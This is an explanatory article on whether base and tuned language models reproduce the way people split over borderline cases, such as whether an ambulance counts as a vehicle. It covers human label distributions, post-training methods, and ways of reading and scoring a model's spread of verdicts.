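# Base and instruction-tuned language models on borderline cases where people disagree

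## Borderline cases, human disagreement and the two kinds of model

A borderline case is one where a concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park, and an ambulance drives in to reach someone who has collapsed. Almost everyone would agree that the rule covers a family car and doesn't cover a picnic blanket. The ambulance is harder to classify because it has an engine and four wheels, but whoever wrote the rule was presumably thinking of ordinary traffic. Competent English speakers who know all the facts can disagree about whether the rule covers it.

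Large language models also produce verdicts on cases like this. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, so it can divide its probability between "yes" and "no", much as a crowd divides its votes, or put nearly all of it on one answer. Which it does may depend on how developers trained it. A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of text. A *tuned model* is a base model after any further training. The chatbots that the public uses, such as ChatGPT, are tuned models. Experiments can test whether base models reproduce the way people split over borderline cases, and whether further training replaces that split with a confident verdict. These tests require a careful account of the human split.

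Suppose we ask 100 people to answer yes or no to whether the ambulance counts as a vehicle under the rule, and 60 say yes. (All the numbers for the park example are invented.) The *human label distribution* for an item is the share of people who give each possible verdict on it, here 0.60 for yes and 0.40 for no. For the family car it might be 0.99 and 0.01, and for a child's tricycle 0.15 and 0.85. If we recorded only the majority verdict, we would write "yes" for both the car and the ambulance, and lose the fact that 40% of people reject that verdict for the ambulance but only 1% reject it for the car.

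Psychologists have collected real distributions of this kind, including for the word "vehicle". In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty Princeton undergraduates to judge whether items belonged to categories, across 540 item-category pairs. All of them accepted a car as a vehicle and none accepted an apartment. For a parachute, 52% of answers were yes and 48% were no, according to Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), *A probabilistic threshold model*.

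### What can split a vote

Several different things can divide people over one item, and only some of them have to do with the concept.

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, describes a *vague* concept as one that picks out a category with no clearly defined boundary, and gives the standard example that there is arguably no precise height at which a man becomes tall. Philosophers dispute whether the boundary is missing or merely unknowable. In practice, people apply the same measure but draw the line at different places. For example, Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, imagine one person who calls a woman tall from 175 centimetres and another who requires 180.

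For Verheyen and Storms, *ambiguity* arises when people apply different criteria. Two judges may disagree about whether a man is bald because one counts hairs while the other looks at where on the scalp they grow. If both counted hairs, the ambiguity would be gone, but they could still disagree about how few hairs make a man bald.

The distinction matters in practice because the two causes produce different patterns of answers. Suppose everyone judges whether an activity is a sport by how strenuous it is. Hiking is more strenuous than darts, so anyone who accepts darts should also accept hiking, and people should differ only in how strenuous an activity must be to count. Someone who accepts darts but rejects hiking breaks this pattern and probably has rules or competition in mind. Given enough answers from enough people, researchers can use a statistical model to look for groups that rank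 the items in different orders. Differences between such groups point to ambiguity, and differences within a group point to vagueness. The terms are not settled. In a later paper, *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) treat both as forms of vagueness, calling it "degree vagueness" when people set different cut-offs and "criterial vagueness" when they use different criteria.

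People can also disagree because some of them lack relevant knowledge. A respondent who has never heard of a velocipede will guess whether it is a vehicle, and one who does not know that the ambulance was answering an emergency call may judge it differently from one who does. Supplying the missing fact would resolve these disagreements. In a borderline case, people can know every relevant fact about the ambulance and still disagree, and on the view that Verheyen and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, neither side has to be mistaken.

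People can also disagree because their values differ. Two people may agree that an ambulance is a vehicle, and even that the rule as written covers it, but disagree about whether to let it in because one of them cares more about the patient than about the rule. How much such differences affect the distribution depends on the wording of the question. "Is an ambulance a vehicle?" excludes most of them, "Should the ambulance be allowed in?" includes them all, and a question about what counts as a vehicle "under the rule" falls somewhere between.

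Finally, some disagreement is plain error, because annotators, the people who label items for researchers, misread questions or press the wrong key. For a long time, language technology researchers usually treated any minority label as such a mistake and kept the majority label as the truth. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) also cautions against the opposite shortcut. Disagreement can come from annotation noise or from real ambiguity in the language, and neither is the same as an item being hard to classify.

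A one-off yes-or-no survey combines all of these. The 60/40 split over the ambulance might contain some of each, but we can't separate them using the two percentages alone.

### People who differ and people who waver

Even when the concept alone is responsible, the same 60/40 survey result can arise in two ways. Sixty people in a hundred may have a concept of vehicle that firmly includes the ambulance, while the other 40 have one that firmly excludes it. Or all hundred may lean slightly towards yes, so that each would say yes on six days out of ten.

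Asking the same people again tells the two apart. If everyone's mind is made up, nobody changes an answer. If everyone is a 60/40 coin, the chance that a given person answers differently on the two occasions is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Mixtures fall between. In general, let *p* be a person's own probability of saying yes, and let *m* be its average over the population. Provided that people answer afresh each time, the expected share of changed answers is

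2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2 Var(*p*),

where Var(*p*) is the variance of *p* from person to person. The more people differ in a stable way, the fewer answers change.

McCloskey and Glucksberg ran this kind of test, with a month between the sessions. Across all items, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed from one session to the next. Verheyen and colleagues report that a 2006 replication by Hampton, Dubois and Yeh found 19% and 10%. These averages include many easy items, on which the students agreed with each other and with themselves. Both kinds of inconsistency were concentrated among items in the middle of the range, such as bookends in the furniture category.

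Answers about the parachute split 52/48. About 50% of them would change on retesting if no student had a settled view, and none would change if every student did. In fact, 30% changed. By the formula, roughly 40% of the variation comes from stable differences between students and 60% from wavering within them. The estimate is rough because only nine of the thirty students changed their answers, and some students may have remembered what they said a month earlier, which would hide part of the wavering. Even so, the result rules out two camps with fixed and opposed concepts for this item.

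The 2010 paper by Verheyen and colleagues offers a formula that accommodates both causes at once. It borrows the Rasch model from aptitude testing, where the model relates a candidate's ability to a question's difficulty. Each item *i* has a position β on a scale of similarity to the category, each person *p* has a threshold θ on the same scale, and the probability that the person says yes is

Pr(yes) = e^(α(β − θ)) / (1 + e^(α(β − θ))),

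where α sets how steeply the probability rises as the item passes the threshold. Take α = 2. A person whose threshold lies one unit below the item says yes 88% of the time, and a person whose threshold lies one unit above it says yes 12% of the time. Those two differ, fairly reliably. Someone whose threshold coincides with the item says yes half the time, and will often give a new answer next month without having changed her mind about anything. An older version of the theory, due to Hampton, had to suppose that her threshold had moved in the meantime, without a good account of why it should.

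This model assumes vagueness without ambiguity, meaning that everyone uses the same scale. Verheyen and colleagues dropped this assumption in a 2019 study. Sixty first-year students at KU Leuven judged 132 items twice, about a month apart. Some items belonged to ordinary categories such as Fish and Sports, others to categories made up for a purpose, such as Things You Rescue from a Burning House. Students could also answer "unknown", which kept some cases of missing knowledge out of the yes and no counts. On average, they changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the made-up ones. Only eight items got the same answer both times from every student, and all eight were clear members, such as a hammer among tools.

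The researchers then fitted a mixture of two Rasch models. Each model describes a group with its own ordering of the items, and the fit assigns each set of answers to the group it resembles more. For 73% of the students, the answers from the two sessions fell into different groups for at least one of the six categories. So a person may think of sports as strenuous activities one month and as competitive games the next. The figure is probably an overestimate, because someone whose answers sit between the two groups can switch by changing only a few responses. Still, disagreement between people and inconsistency within a person are not fully separate, because some of the inconsistency consists of one person switching between the same criteria that divide different people.

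### How many concepts behind one word

By contrast, *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the most ambitious attempt to count the concepts in a population, found evidence of stable differences between people. The researchers recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about American politicians. Each person received one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", one for each pair of the nine other animals. Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

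To find out how many distinct patterns of answers there were, Marti and colleagues used a *Chinese restaurant process*, a clustering method that does not fix the number of clusters in advance. The name comes from an analogy in which people are diners and clusters are tables. Each new diner joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a constant, which the researchers set to 1. This favors few clusters. The method weighs that preference against how well the clusters account for the answers, since people in the same cluster should answer alike. The researchers set the noise level so that two answers drawn from one cluster match 88% of the time, the same rate at which individuals matched themselves. Differences between people therefore support a new cluster only when they are larger than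 one person's typical inconsistency.

With samples of up to about 100 people for each word, the method found between 5 and 13 clusters for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians. Two people picked at random had roughly a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same cluster for an animal and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. A second experiment used questions about features ("Is a finch smart?") instead of similarity and produced similar counts. People agreed that seals are slippery but disagreed about whether they are graceful.

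*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), which ran the same similarity task on language models, gives the human probability of more than one concept as 0.43 for animals (95% interval 0.39 to 0.48) and 0.69 for politicians (0.66 to 0.72), and attributes both figures to Marti and colleagues. The original paper makes a stronger claim, that for every word the probability that the population holds only a single concept is close to zero. If so, the probability of more than one is close to 1, and 0.43 cannot be the same quantity. Both papers find that politicians divide people more than animals do. The two figures are useful as the human baseline in Murthy and colleagues' comparison with models, but the original paper's result is the better description of people.

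The other number is agreement between people, which Marti and colleagues put at 50% on average, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. They take the average to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share *p* of a large group picks one of two options, two random members agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never less than one half. A value of 33% therefore cannot be a plain rate of matching answers. An average of 50% could be one only if every question divided people evenly, and the same data include questions with agreement above 80%. It is safer to conclude only that people were much less consistent with each other than with themselves.

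Another reason not to treat this study as conflicting with the earlier ones is that Marti and colleagues repeated each question within one sitting, while McCloskey and Glucksberg waited a month. A person who sees the same pair twice within a few dozen questions can remember her first answer or keep using the criterion she started with. The 88% match therefore shows that people have a stable way of looking at finches for the length of an experiment, but not that they would have the same one four weeks later. The switching that Verheyen and colleagues found suggests that a fair number would not. Similarity judgements also differ from judgements about membership, since two people can rank animals differently by likeness to a finch and never disagree about whether something is a finch.

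People were also poor at judging how many others agreed with them. Marti and colleagues asked respondents to guess how many people in a hundred would give the same answer as they did. The guesses stayed near two thirds over most of the range of actual agreement, and even respondents whose answer almost nobody shared mostly believed they were in the majority.

Stable differences between people and wavering by individuals both contribute to a human label distribution, in proportions that vary with the item and with the time between questions. The distribution shows only the share of voters who gave each answer, so a language model that answers "yes" with probability 0.60 matches the ambulance vote equally well whether the hundred voters were settled or undecided.

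### Whether a split survives more respondents

A sceptic could still say that annotators split mostly because too few people were asked, or because they were careless. Five annotators who split three to two might come from a nearly unanimous population.

Researchers in language technology tested this with *natural language inference*, a task in which people read a context and a statement and decide whether the statement is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction), or neither (neutral). Items can be borderline between these labels, just as parachutes are a borderline case of vehicles. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had 50 independent annotators rate items on a graded scale instead of choosing one of the three labels. According to the summary by Nie, Zhou and Bansal in *What Can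 We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), they concluded from roughly 19,840 annotations that the disagreements are reproducible, whereas random mistakes would not recur with a new group of people.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected more annotations and kept the three labels. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new annotations for each of 4,645 items. They took 3,113 of these items from two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI, choosing ones on which at most three of the five original annotators had agreed. The other 1,532 are the complete development set of a related task, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for a pair of events.

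The team wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not treat it as a sign of bad work. Instead, they screened workers with control items on which more than 95% of 50 annotators had agreed. New workers had to answer five of these items correctly to begin, then pass a training round with 75% accuracy. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden control, and workers whose accuracy fell below 75% lost access. On the SNLI and MNLI items, about 40% of candidates failed the entry test, and the later checks blocked a further 14%. The remaining disagreement was among people who had shown they understood the task, which answers much of the objection that annotators were careless.

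With more labels, an item can turn out to be more contested than it first appeared, or less. One SNLI item describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and asks whether the person is falling to safety with the parachute. The original five annotators split three to two for entailment, while a hundred annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. Another item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and asks whether she is listening to music. The original vote was also three to two for entailment, but 93 of the hundred chose neutral, so the original split was an accident of the small sample. Over the whole set, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the items from the explanation task, where the old label had come from a single annotator.

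The sceptic is therefore right about some items and wrong about many others. Five votes don't reliably show how opinion is distributed on any single item, but on many items a hundred careful people remain divided. It is harder to say how common such items are in ordinary text, because Nie and colleagues chose the SNLI and MNLI items for their low agreement. The items in the explanation task were not chosen this way, and on most of them people either largely agreed or were strongly divided.

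In ChaosNLI, each person gave one label, and those who were unsure were told to choose the best category, so the labels can't show whether a split vote reflects different readings or individual uncertainty. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators label each of 225 SNLI items and rate their confidence in each label from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 on unanimous items and 4.67 on items that split three to two. Annotators were less confident when they disagreed, but people on both sides still felt fairly sure. The sample was small, and the repeat studies show that people who feel sure may still answer differently a month later. Even so, the ratings are evidence against the idea that split votes come mostly from annotators who are unsure.

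### How a base model becomes a tuned model

To make a base model, developers collect a very large body of text, cut it into tokens, and feed stretches of it to a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next, and adjusts the numbers so that the penalty would have been a little smaller. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of text (*pretraining*) produces a system that continues a passage the way such passages tend to continue. It does not yet reliably answer questions. Given only "Is an ambulance a vehicle?", a base model may well produce five more quiz questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Researchers who want a verdict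 from it write a passage in which a verdict is the natural next word.

All training after this stage is *post-training*, and it comes in several kinds that developers usually combine.

*Instruction tuning* is supervised training on example instructions and responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests followed by suitable replies, so the model learns to reply. Each request typically has a single response. If the ambulance question appears at all, it probably appears once, with one answer.

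*Preference tuning* trains the model toward responses that human or AI raters prefer. The model generates two or more responses to the same request, and a rater picks the best one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers commonly use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how raters would score a response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less so. Murthy and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as a similar process that uses synthetic preferences instead of human ones.

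*Reasoning training*, often called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The model works through a mathematics problem or writes code, a program checks the result against the known answer or a set of tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Borderline cases such as the ambulance have no answer key, so any effect of reasoning training on them must come indirectly, through habits the model carries over from tasks with one right answer.

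A tuned model may have gone through one or all of these stages, so a difference between it and a base model does not by itself show which stage caused the difference.

### Why the two kinds of model should differ

The reason to expect a difference lies in what each procedure rewards. Suppose that, wherever the training text raises the ambulance question, the next word is "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. If the model gives "yes" the probability *p*, its average penalty is

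−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*).

The penalty is smallest at *p* = 0.6, where it is about 0.67. If a model gave the majority verdict a probability of 0.99, its penalty would be about 1.85, because it would be badly wrong two times in five. Pretraining thus penalises overconfidence, and a model minimises its penalty by reproducing the distribution of verdicts.

Now suppose that raters compare a response that says yes with one that says no, and that each rater prefers her own verdict. A model that says "yes" with probability *p* gets an average approval of

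0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*,

which goes on rising until *p* = 1. Saying yes every time pleases 60% of raters. Matching the distribution pleases 52%. A training procedure that aims at approval therefore pushes towards the majority verdict however slim the majority, though developers normally restrain the push by penalising departures from the model they started with.

Both halves of this argument about incentives are idealised. Pretraining rewards matching the distribution of *text*, which can differ from the distribution of answers in a survey. People rarely write that a car is a vehicle, they write at length about disputed cases, and some people write far more than others. A base model could therefore predict text perfectly and still put the ambulance at 0.80 or 0.30. It also has to infer the distribution from related passages, since the exact question may never have appeared in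 its training data.

However, if most raters prefer a response which explains that people disagree about ambulances, preference tuning will favour that response, and the model may describe a disagreement that would not show in its answers if it had to say yes or no. The calculation also assumes that raters are divided about the ambulance in the same proportions as the public. A small group of raters working from one set of written guidelines could easily agree with each other more than the public does, and their majority could hold the opposite view.

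## How a model's spread of verdicts is read and scored

If this account of the incentives is right, a base model should divide its verdicts on the ambulance case, and a tuned model should mostly give the same one. To check this, researchers have to obtain a distribution of verdicts from each model and measure how far it is from the distribution of human labels. There are several ways to do each step, and the choice of method can create an apparent difference between base and tuned models or hide a real one.

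### Probabilities of the answer tokens

The most direct method is to read the probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens. The researcher writes out the question, lists the options under letters or numbers, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and records the probability of each label. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, call this log probability estimation. For a yes-or-no question, their estimate is

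P(yes) = (probability of all tokens that mean yes) / (probability of all tokens that mean yes or no).

Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.30, "yes" has 0.12, "No" has 0.28, and the other 0.30 goes to tokens that are not answers. Then P(yes) is 0.42/0.70, or 0.60. Dividing by 0.70 is called *renormalising*, and the result does not show how much probability went to tokens that are not answers.

Reading verdicts from token probabilities requires no sampling, but companies often restrict access to those probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned at most the five most probable tokens, so Lee and colleagues counted a verdict outside the top five as zero. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave a missing option the smaller of the leftover probability and the lowest probability they had observed. When a tuned model is very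 confident, such conventions can determine whether the minority verdict gets a little probability or none.

The spread also depends on whether the model writes anything before its verdict. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had tuned models score the quality of texts, and they recorded the probability of each possible score. On one collection of texts, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.103 when it scored immediately and 0.039 when it first wrote a short explanation. An explanation that focuses on the ambulance's engine leads naturally to "yes", while one that focuses on the purpose of the rule leads naturally to "no". Probabilities read after a single explanation therefore miss the variation between explanations.

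### Repeated sampling

The researcher can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. Lee and colleagues call this Monte Carlo estimation, and the estimate is simply

P(yes) = (number of samples that answer yes) / (number of samples).

Repeated sampling works with any model that returns text, even when its answers are several words long, but the resulting estimate has sampling error. If a model's true probability of answering yes is 0.60, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 0.05, with 100 samples, and about 0.15 with ten.

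The spread of sampled verdicts also depends on the *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, sampling follows the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures make the most probable answer more frequent. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, drew ten samples per item, using a temperature of 0.7 for conventional tuned models. At 0.7, a model with a probability of 0.60 for yes would answer yes about 64% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.85 would do so about 92% of the time. Some of the apparent confidence in the counts would therefore come from the temperature rather than from training.

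Lee and colleagues liken each sample to a label from a separate annotator, and the token probabilities to one person's scores for all the options. Both methods measure the same property of a model, though, so they don't correspond to the difference between people who disagree and people who waver. When the answer is a single token and the temperature is 1, an option's share of the samples converges on its token probability, so large gaps between the methods must come from the procedure. On one set of ChaosNLI items, with the same numbered options, the distance between the human distribution and that of Stable Vicuna, a tuned model, was 0.328 by token probabilities and 0.504 by sampling. The two distances were much closer for most of the other models. Sampling error is much too small to explain Stable Vicuna's gap, so the remaining explanations are the decoding settings and the rules for matching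 outputs to options.

In a variant of this method, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked tuned models for 30 answers in a single reply. Each answer then depends on the ones before it, so a model can balance the totals. Thirty answers also give only a rough estimate of a distribution. Even 30 draws from the true human distribution would have differed from it by 0.115 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

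### Simulated persons

To simulate a population's answers, social scientists often describe a person in the prompt, ask the model for that person's answer, and repeat this for many different people. The pooled answers form the distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used this method to ask the tuned model GPT-4o 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They wrote 100 descriptions that combined race, sex, age, education, income and party. To measure how much each simulated person's answers varied, they took 100 pairs of a person and a question and ran each pair 50 times. In 57% of the pairs, the answer was the same every time.

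Even if each simulated person always gave the same answer, the pooled distribution could still be right if the simulated people differed from one another as real people do. However, the pooled answers were 0.46 away from Pew's results on the same 0-to-1 scale. The descriptions can also introduce stereotypes. When Meister and colleagues asked tuned models to simulate Democrats' interest in various books, the average simulated Democrat was "very likely" to read a book 25% of the time and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 12% and 33% for real Democrats.

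For borderline cases, the traits that vary across the descriptions of simulated people may have nothing to do with the disagreement. There is little reason to think, for example, that income or party decides whether someone counts a parachute as a vehicle.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried a version without descriptions, in which models filled in a census questionnaire one question at a time, with the earlier answers included in each new prompt. They then trained a classifier to tell the results from real census records, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time for every model. Argyle and colleagues had reported better results in 2023, but they gave the model a real respondent's answers to every other question and asked it to fill in the missing one, which is much easier than inventing a realistic population.

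### Stated estimates

Finally, the researcher can ask the model directly what share of people would say the ambulance counts as a vehicle under the rule. The model writes a percentage, or one for each option if there are several, so one reply gives the whole distribution.

A *stated estimate* measures what a model can report about people, not how it divides its own verdicts. A model might estimate that 60% of people would answer yes and still answer yes every time someone asks for its verdict. For tuned models, stated estimates usually come closer to survey results than sampled answers do. They suit base models less well, since these don't reliably respond to requests. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets of human answers, therefore used token probabilities for base models and stated estimates for tuned models. Any gap between base and tuned scores then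 combines the effect of training with the effect of asking a different question.

### Scoring the match

Let *p* be the share of people who answer yes to an item, *q* the model's share, and *N* the number of items. The *mean absolute difference* is

(1/*N*) Σ |*p* − *q*|.

For yes-or-no questions, |*p* − *q*| is also the *total variation distance*, the 0-to-1 scale used above. With more than two options, total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences across the options. Papers use several names for these quantities, including "distribution calibration error" and "distributional alignment".

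*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two. If *P* is the human distribution, *Q* the model's and *M* their average, it is

½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)),

summed over the possible answers *x*. Suppose people split 0.60/0.40 on the ambulance and a model always answers yes. The average distribution is 0.80/0.20, the two KL terms are 0.105 and 0.223, and the divergence is 0.16. Lee and colleagues report its square root, which would be 0.40. With logarithms to base 2, the same two figures become 0.24 and 0.49. Values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

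*Variance correlation* measures whether a model is more divided on the items that divide people more. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. Ni and colleagues compute this for the humans and the model on every item and take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across items:

corr(*p*(1 − *p*), *q*(1 − *q*)).

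An invented example shows how the scores can conflict. People answer yes to three items at rates of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.05, so only the middle item is contested. A flat model splits evenly between yes and no on every item, a fully sharp model always gives the majority verdict, and a graded model favors the majority verdict on each item by different amounts.

| Model | Share of yes on the three items | Mean absolute difference | Error on the contested item | Variance correlation |
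|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | undefined |
| Fully sharp | 1, 1, 0 | 0.17 | 0.40 | undefined |
| Graded | 0.85, 0.55, 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

By mean absolute difference, the fully sharp model does twice as well as the flat one, even though it is wrong by 0.40 on the only item where people disagree. Variance correlation can't distinguish these two models because it is undefined for both. The flat model's variance is 0.25 on every item and the sharp model's is 0, and a correlation requires both quantities to vary. The graded model's correlation is 1.00 partly because there are only three items. A model that answered 0.05, 0.60 and 0.95 would get both easy items backwards and have a mean absolute difference of 0.60, but its correlation would also be 1.00. The two scores therefore need to be reported together.

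The ranking depends on the share of contested items, *c*. Suppose these are all like the middle item and the rest are like the other two. The flat model's average error is then 0.45 − 0.35*c* and the sharp model's is 0.05 + 0.35*c*, so the sharp model wins when fewer than 57% of the items are contested. It also beats the graded model, whose average error is 0.10 − 0.05*c*, when fewer than one item in eight is contested. A dataset of mostly easy items can therefore favor a model that no longer reflects any disagreement.

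On real datasets, a flat distribution can be closer to the human answers than one that puts everything on the most popular answer. Meister and colleagues drew many of their questions from sets that researchers had selected because groups of people disagreed about them. The flat distribution missed the human answers by 0.36 on average, while putting everything on the most popular answer missed by 0.71.

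Contested items therefore need separate scores. Ni and colleagues did this by drawing two sets from each dataset, a random sample of 1,000 items and a set of 200 items on which a third to a half of annotators held the minority view. They computed variance correlation only on the random sample, which makes sense because human variance in the contested set ranges only from 0.22 to 0.25.

But scores on contested items alone can favor a model that is uncertain about nearly everything. When Lee and colleagues picked out the 100 ChaosNLI items with the most disagreement, Stable Vicuna matched the human distribution most closely, though it had been right on only 34% of the SNLI items, where guessing gets 33%. The arithmetic above explains the match better than coincidence, as they called it. Stable Vicuna's distributions were nearly flat on almost every item, so they were close to any nearly even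 split.

One safeguard is to report how a flat distribution would score. Hu and colleagues build this into their score, which is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does only as well as a flat distribution. They divide the model's total variation distance on each item by the flat distribution's average distance over the whole dataset, subtract the result from 1, and multiply by 100. In the invented example, the flat model scores 0, the sharp model 50 and the graded model 75. Of the 45 real models they tested, ten scored below 0.

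### What else differs between a base model and its tuned version

Researchers usually give a base model a plain passage and a tuned model a chat format, with markers that separate the user's message from the reply. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines how models choose a number between 1 and 30. It compares 15 base models with their tuned versions using exact token probabilities, which avoids sampling error. In all 15 pairs, the tuned version's distribution was less even. But the prompts also differed, because the tuned versions were given a chat format with the start of the reply already filled in.

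Jang and colleagues separated the effect of tuning from that of prompt format on a different task, in which the model had to sample from a distribution specified in the prompt. They kept the prompt fixed, so format alone couldn't account for any change, and added the weight changes from tuning to the base model a fraction at a time. With the full change added, the distance from the specified distribution rose from 0.198 to 0.459 for the Qwen2.5 model and from 0.236 to 0.317 for OLMo-2.

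The question's wording also has to match what the human annotators saw, because people disagree about different items when the question changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 people judge the same chatbot responses twice, once by rating each response and once by choosing between two. Disagreement on an item under one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with disagreement under the other. Only two people judged each item, so chance probably lowers that figure. Even so, it would be risky to compare a model's answers to "Is an ambulance a vehicle?" with human answers to "Should the ambulance be allowed in?"

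Multiple-choice prompts are also a problem because models favour certain letters and positions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the preference for "A" by showing the options in different orders and comparing the average probability of "A" with the share it should get by chance. All the models had a substantial bias, which was strongest in the small ones and about as strong in tuned models as in base models. The researchers suspected that models favoured "A" because it so often begins an English sentence. When they relabelled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models favoured "I". Neutral letters such as "R" and "S" reduced the letter bias somewhat but increased the position bias.

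The usual remedy for order bias is to average over all the orders of the options, but this can make a biased model look evenly divided. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.9 whatever A stands for. It answers yes with probability 0.9 when yes is option A and 0.1 when yes is option B, so the average is 0.5, even though the model strongly favoured one answer on each prompt and ignored the content of both.

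Renormalising can mislead in a similar way. If a base model gives "Yes" 0.02 and "No" 0.01 because most of the probability went to other continuations, the renormalised distribution is 0.67/0.33, which looks like a moderate lean shared by many people. Studies of base models should report how much probability the valid answers received, as some do. Keeping the invalid answers also causes problems. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models produce random values, found that base models gave more varied outputs but occasionally gave values outside the permitted range, which worsened their divergence scores. Tuning reduced these errors but often made the outputs less varied.

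### Whether a base model's spread is only noise

The main objection to reading a base model's spread as human disagreement comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. They put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 base and tuned models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compared the answers with census data on about 3.2 million people. They measured spread by *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and 1 when it is spread evenly across the answers.

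How evenly people's answers are spread varies a great deal between questions. The question about sex divides people almost evenly, while nearly everyone answers no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models had similar entropy on both questions. Before any correction, entropy depended mainly on model size. Small models concentrated on "A", while larger ones often spread their answers almost evenly. After averaging over the orders of the options, base models had a normalised entropy of about 1, regardless of model size or question.

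Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but most of these models came no closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the closest, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The models best matched the social groups whose own answers were closest to an even split, which also gave a simple explanation for earlier claims that models represent some groups better than others.

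On this view, a base model that gives the ambulance 0.50 has no information about how people judge ambulances. Its error is only 0.10, but this is an accident, because it would have given the family car 0.50 too. Tuning would then appear to destroy a real match with human disagreement.

The census questions are quite different from borderline cases. The answer to "What is this person's sex?" depends on someone the prompt doesn't describe, whereas a question about an ambulance in a park contains the facts that people disagree about. This difference doesn't answer the objection, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same pattern with thousands of questions from opinion surveys, which don't depend on a missing person in that way. Prompt wording doesn't easily explain the results either, since they held across eight variations for the models with public weights.

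Later base models do somewhat better. On Hu and colleagues' scale, where a flat spread of answers scores 0, the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, though the much smaller Gemma-3-4B scored −0.65. A positive score means that the model's answers carry some information about how people answer. It doesn't show that the model is more divided where people are more divided, because a model can get the same score by favoring the majority answer on easy items.

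An item-by-item test would answer the objection. It would use items with many annotators each, ranging from unanimous to evenly split, and balance the order and labels of the options. The base model's spread should widen on the items that divide people, and it should lean toward the verdicts they favor. As a check, researchers could shuffle the human distributions among the items and score the model again. The flat model's mean absolute difference would not change, because it gives every item the same distribution, but a model that responds to the content should do clearly worse. Scoring a second group of annotators against the first would show how close a match to expect.

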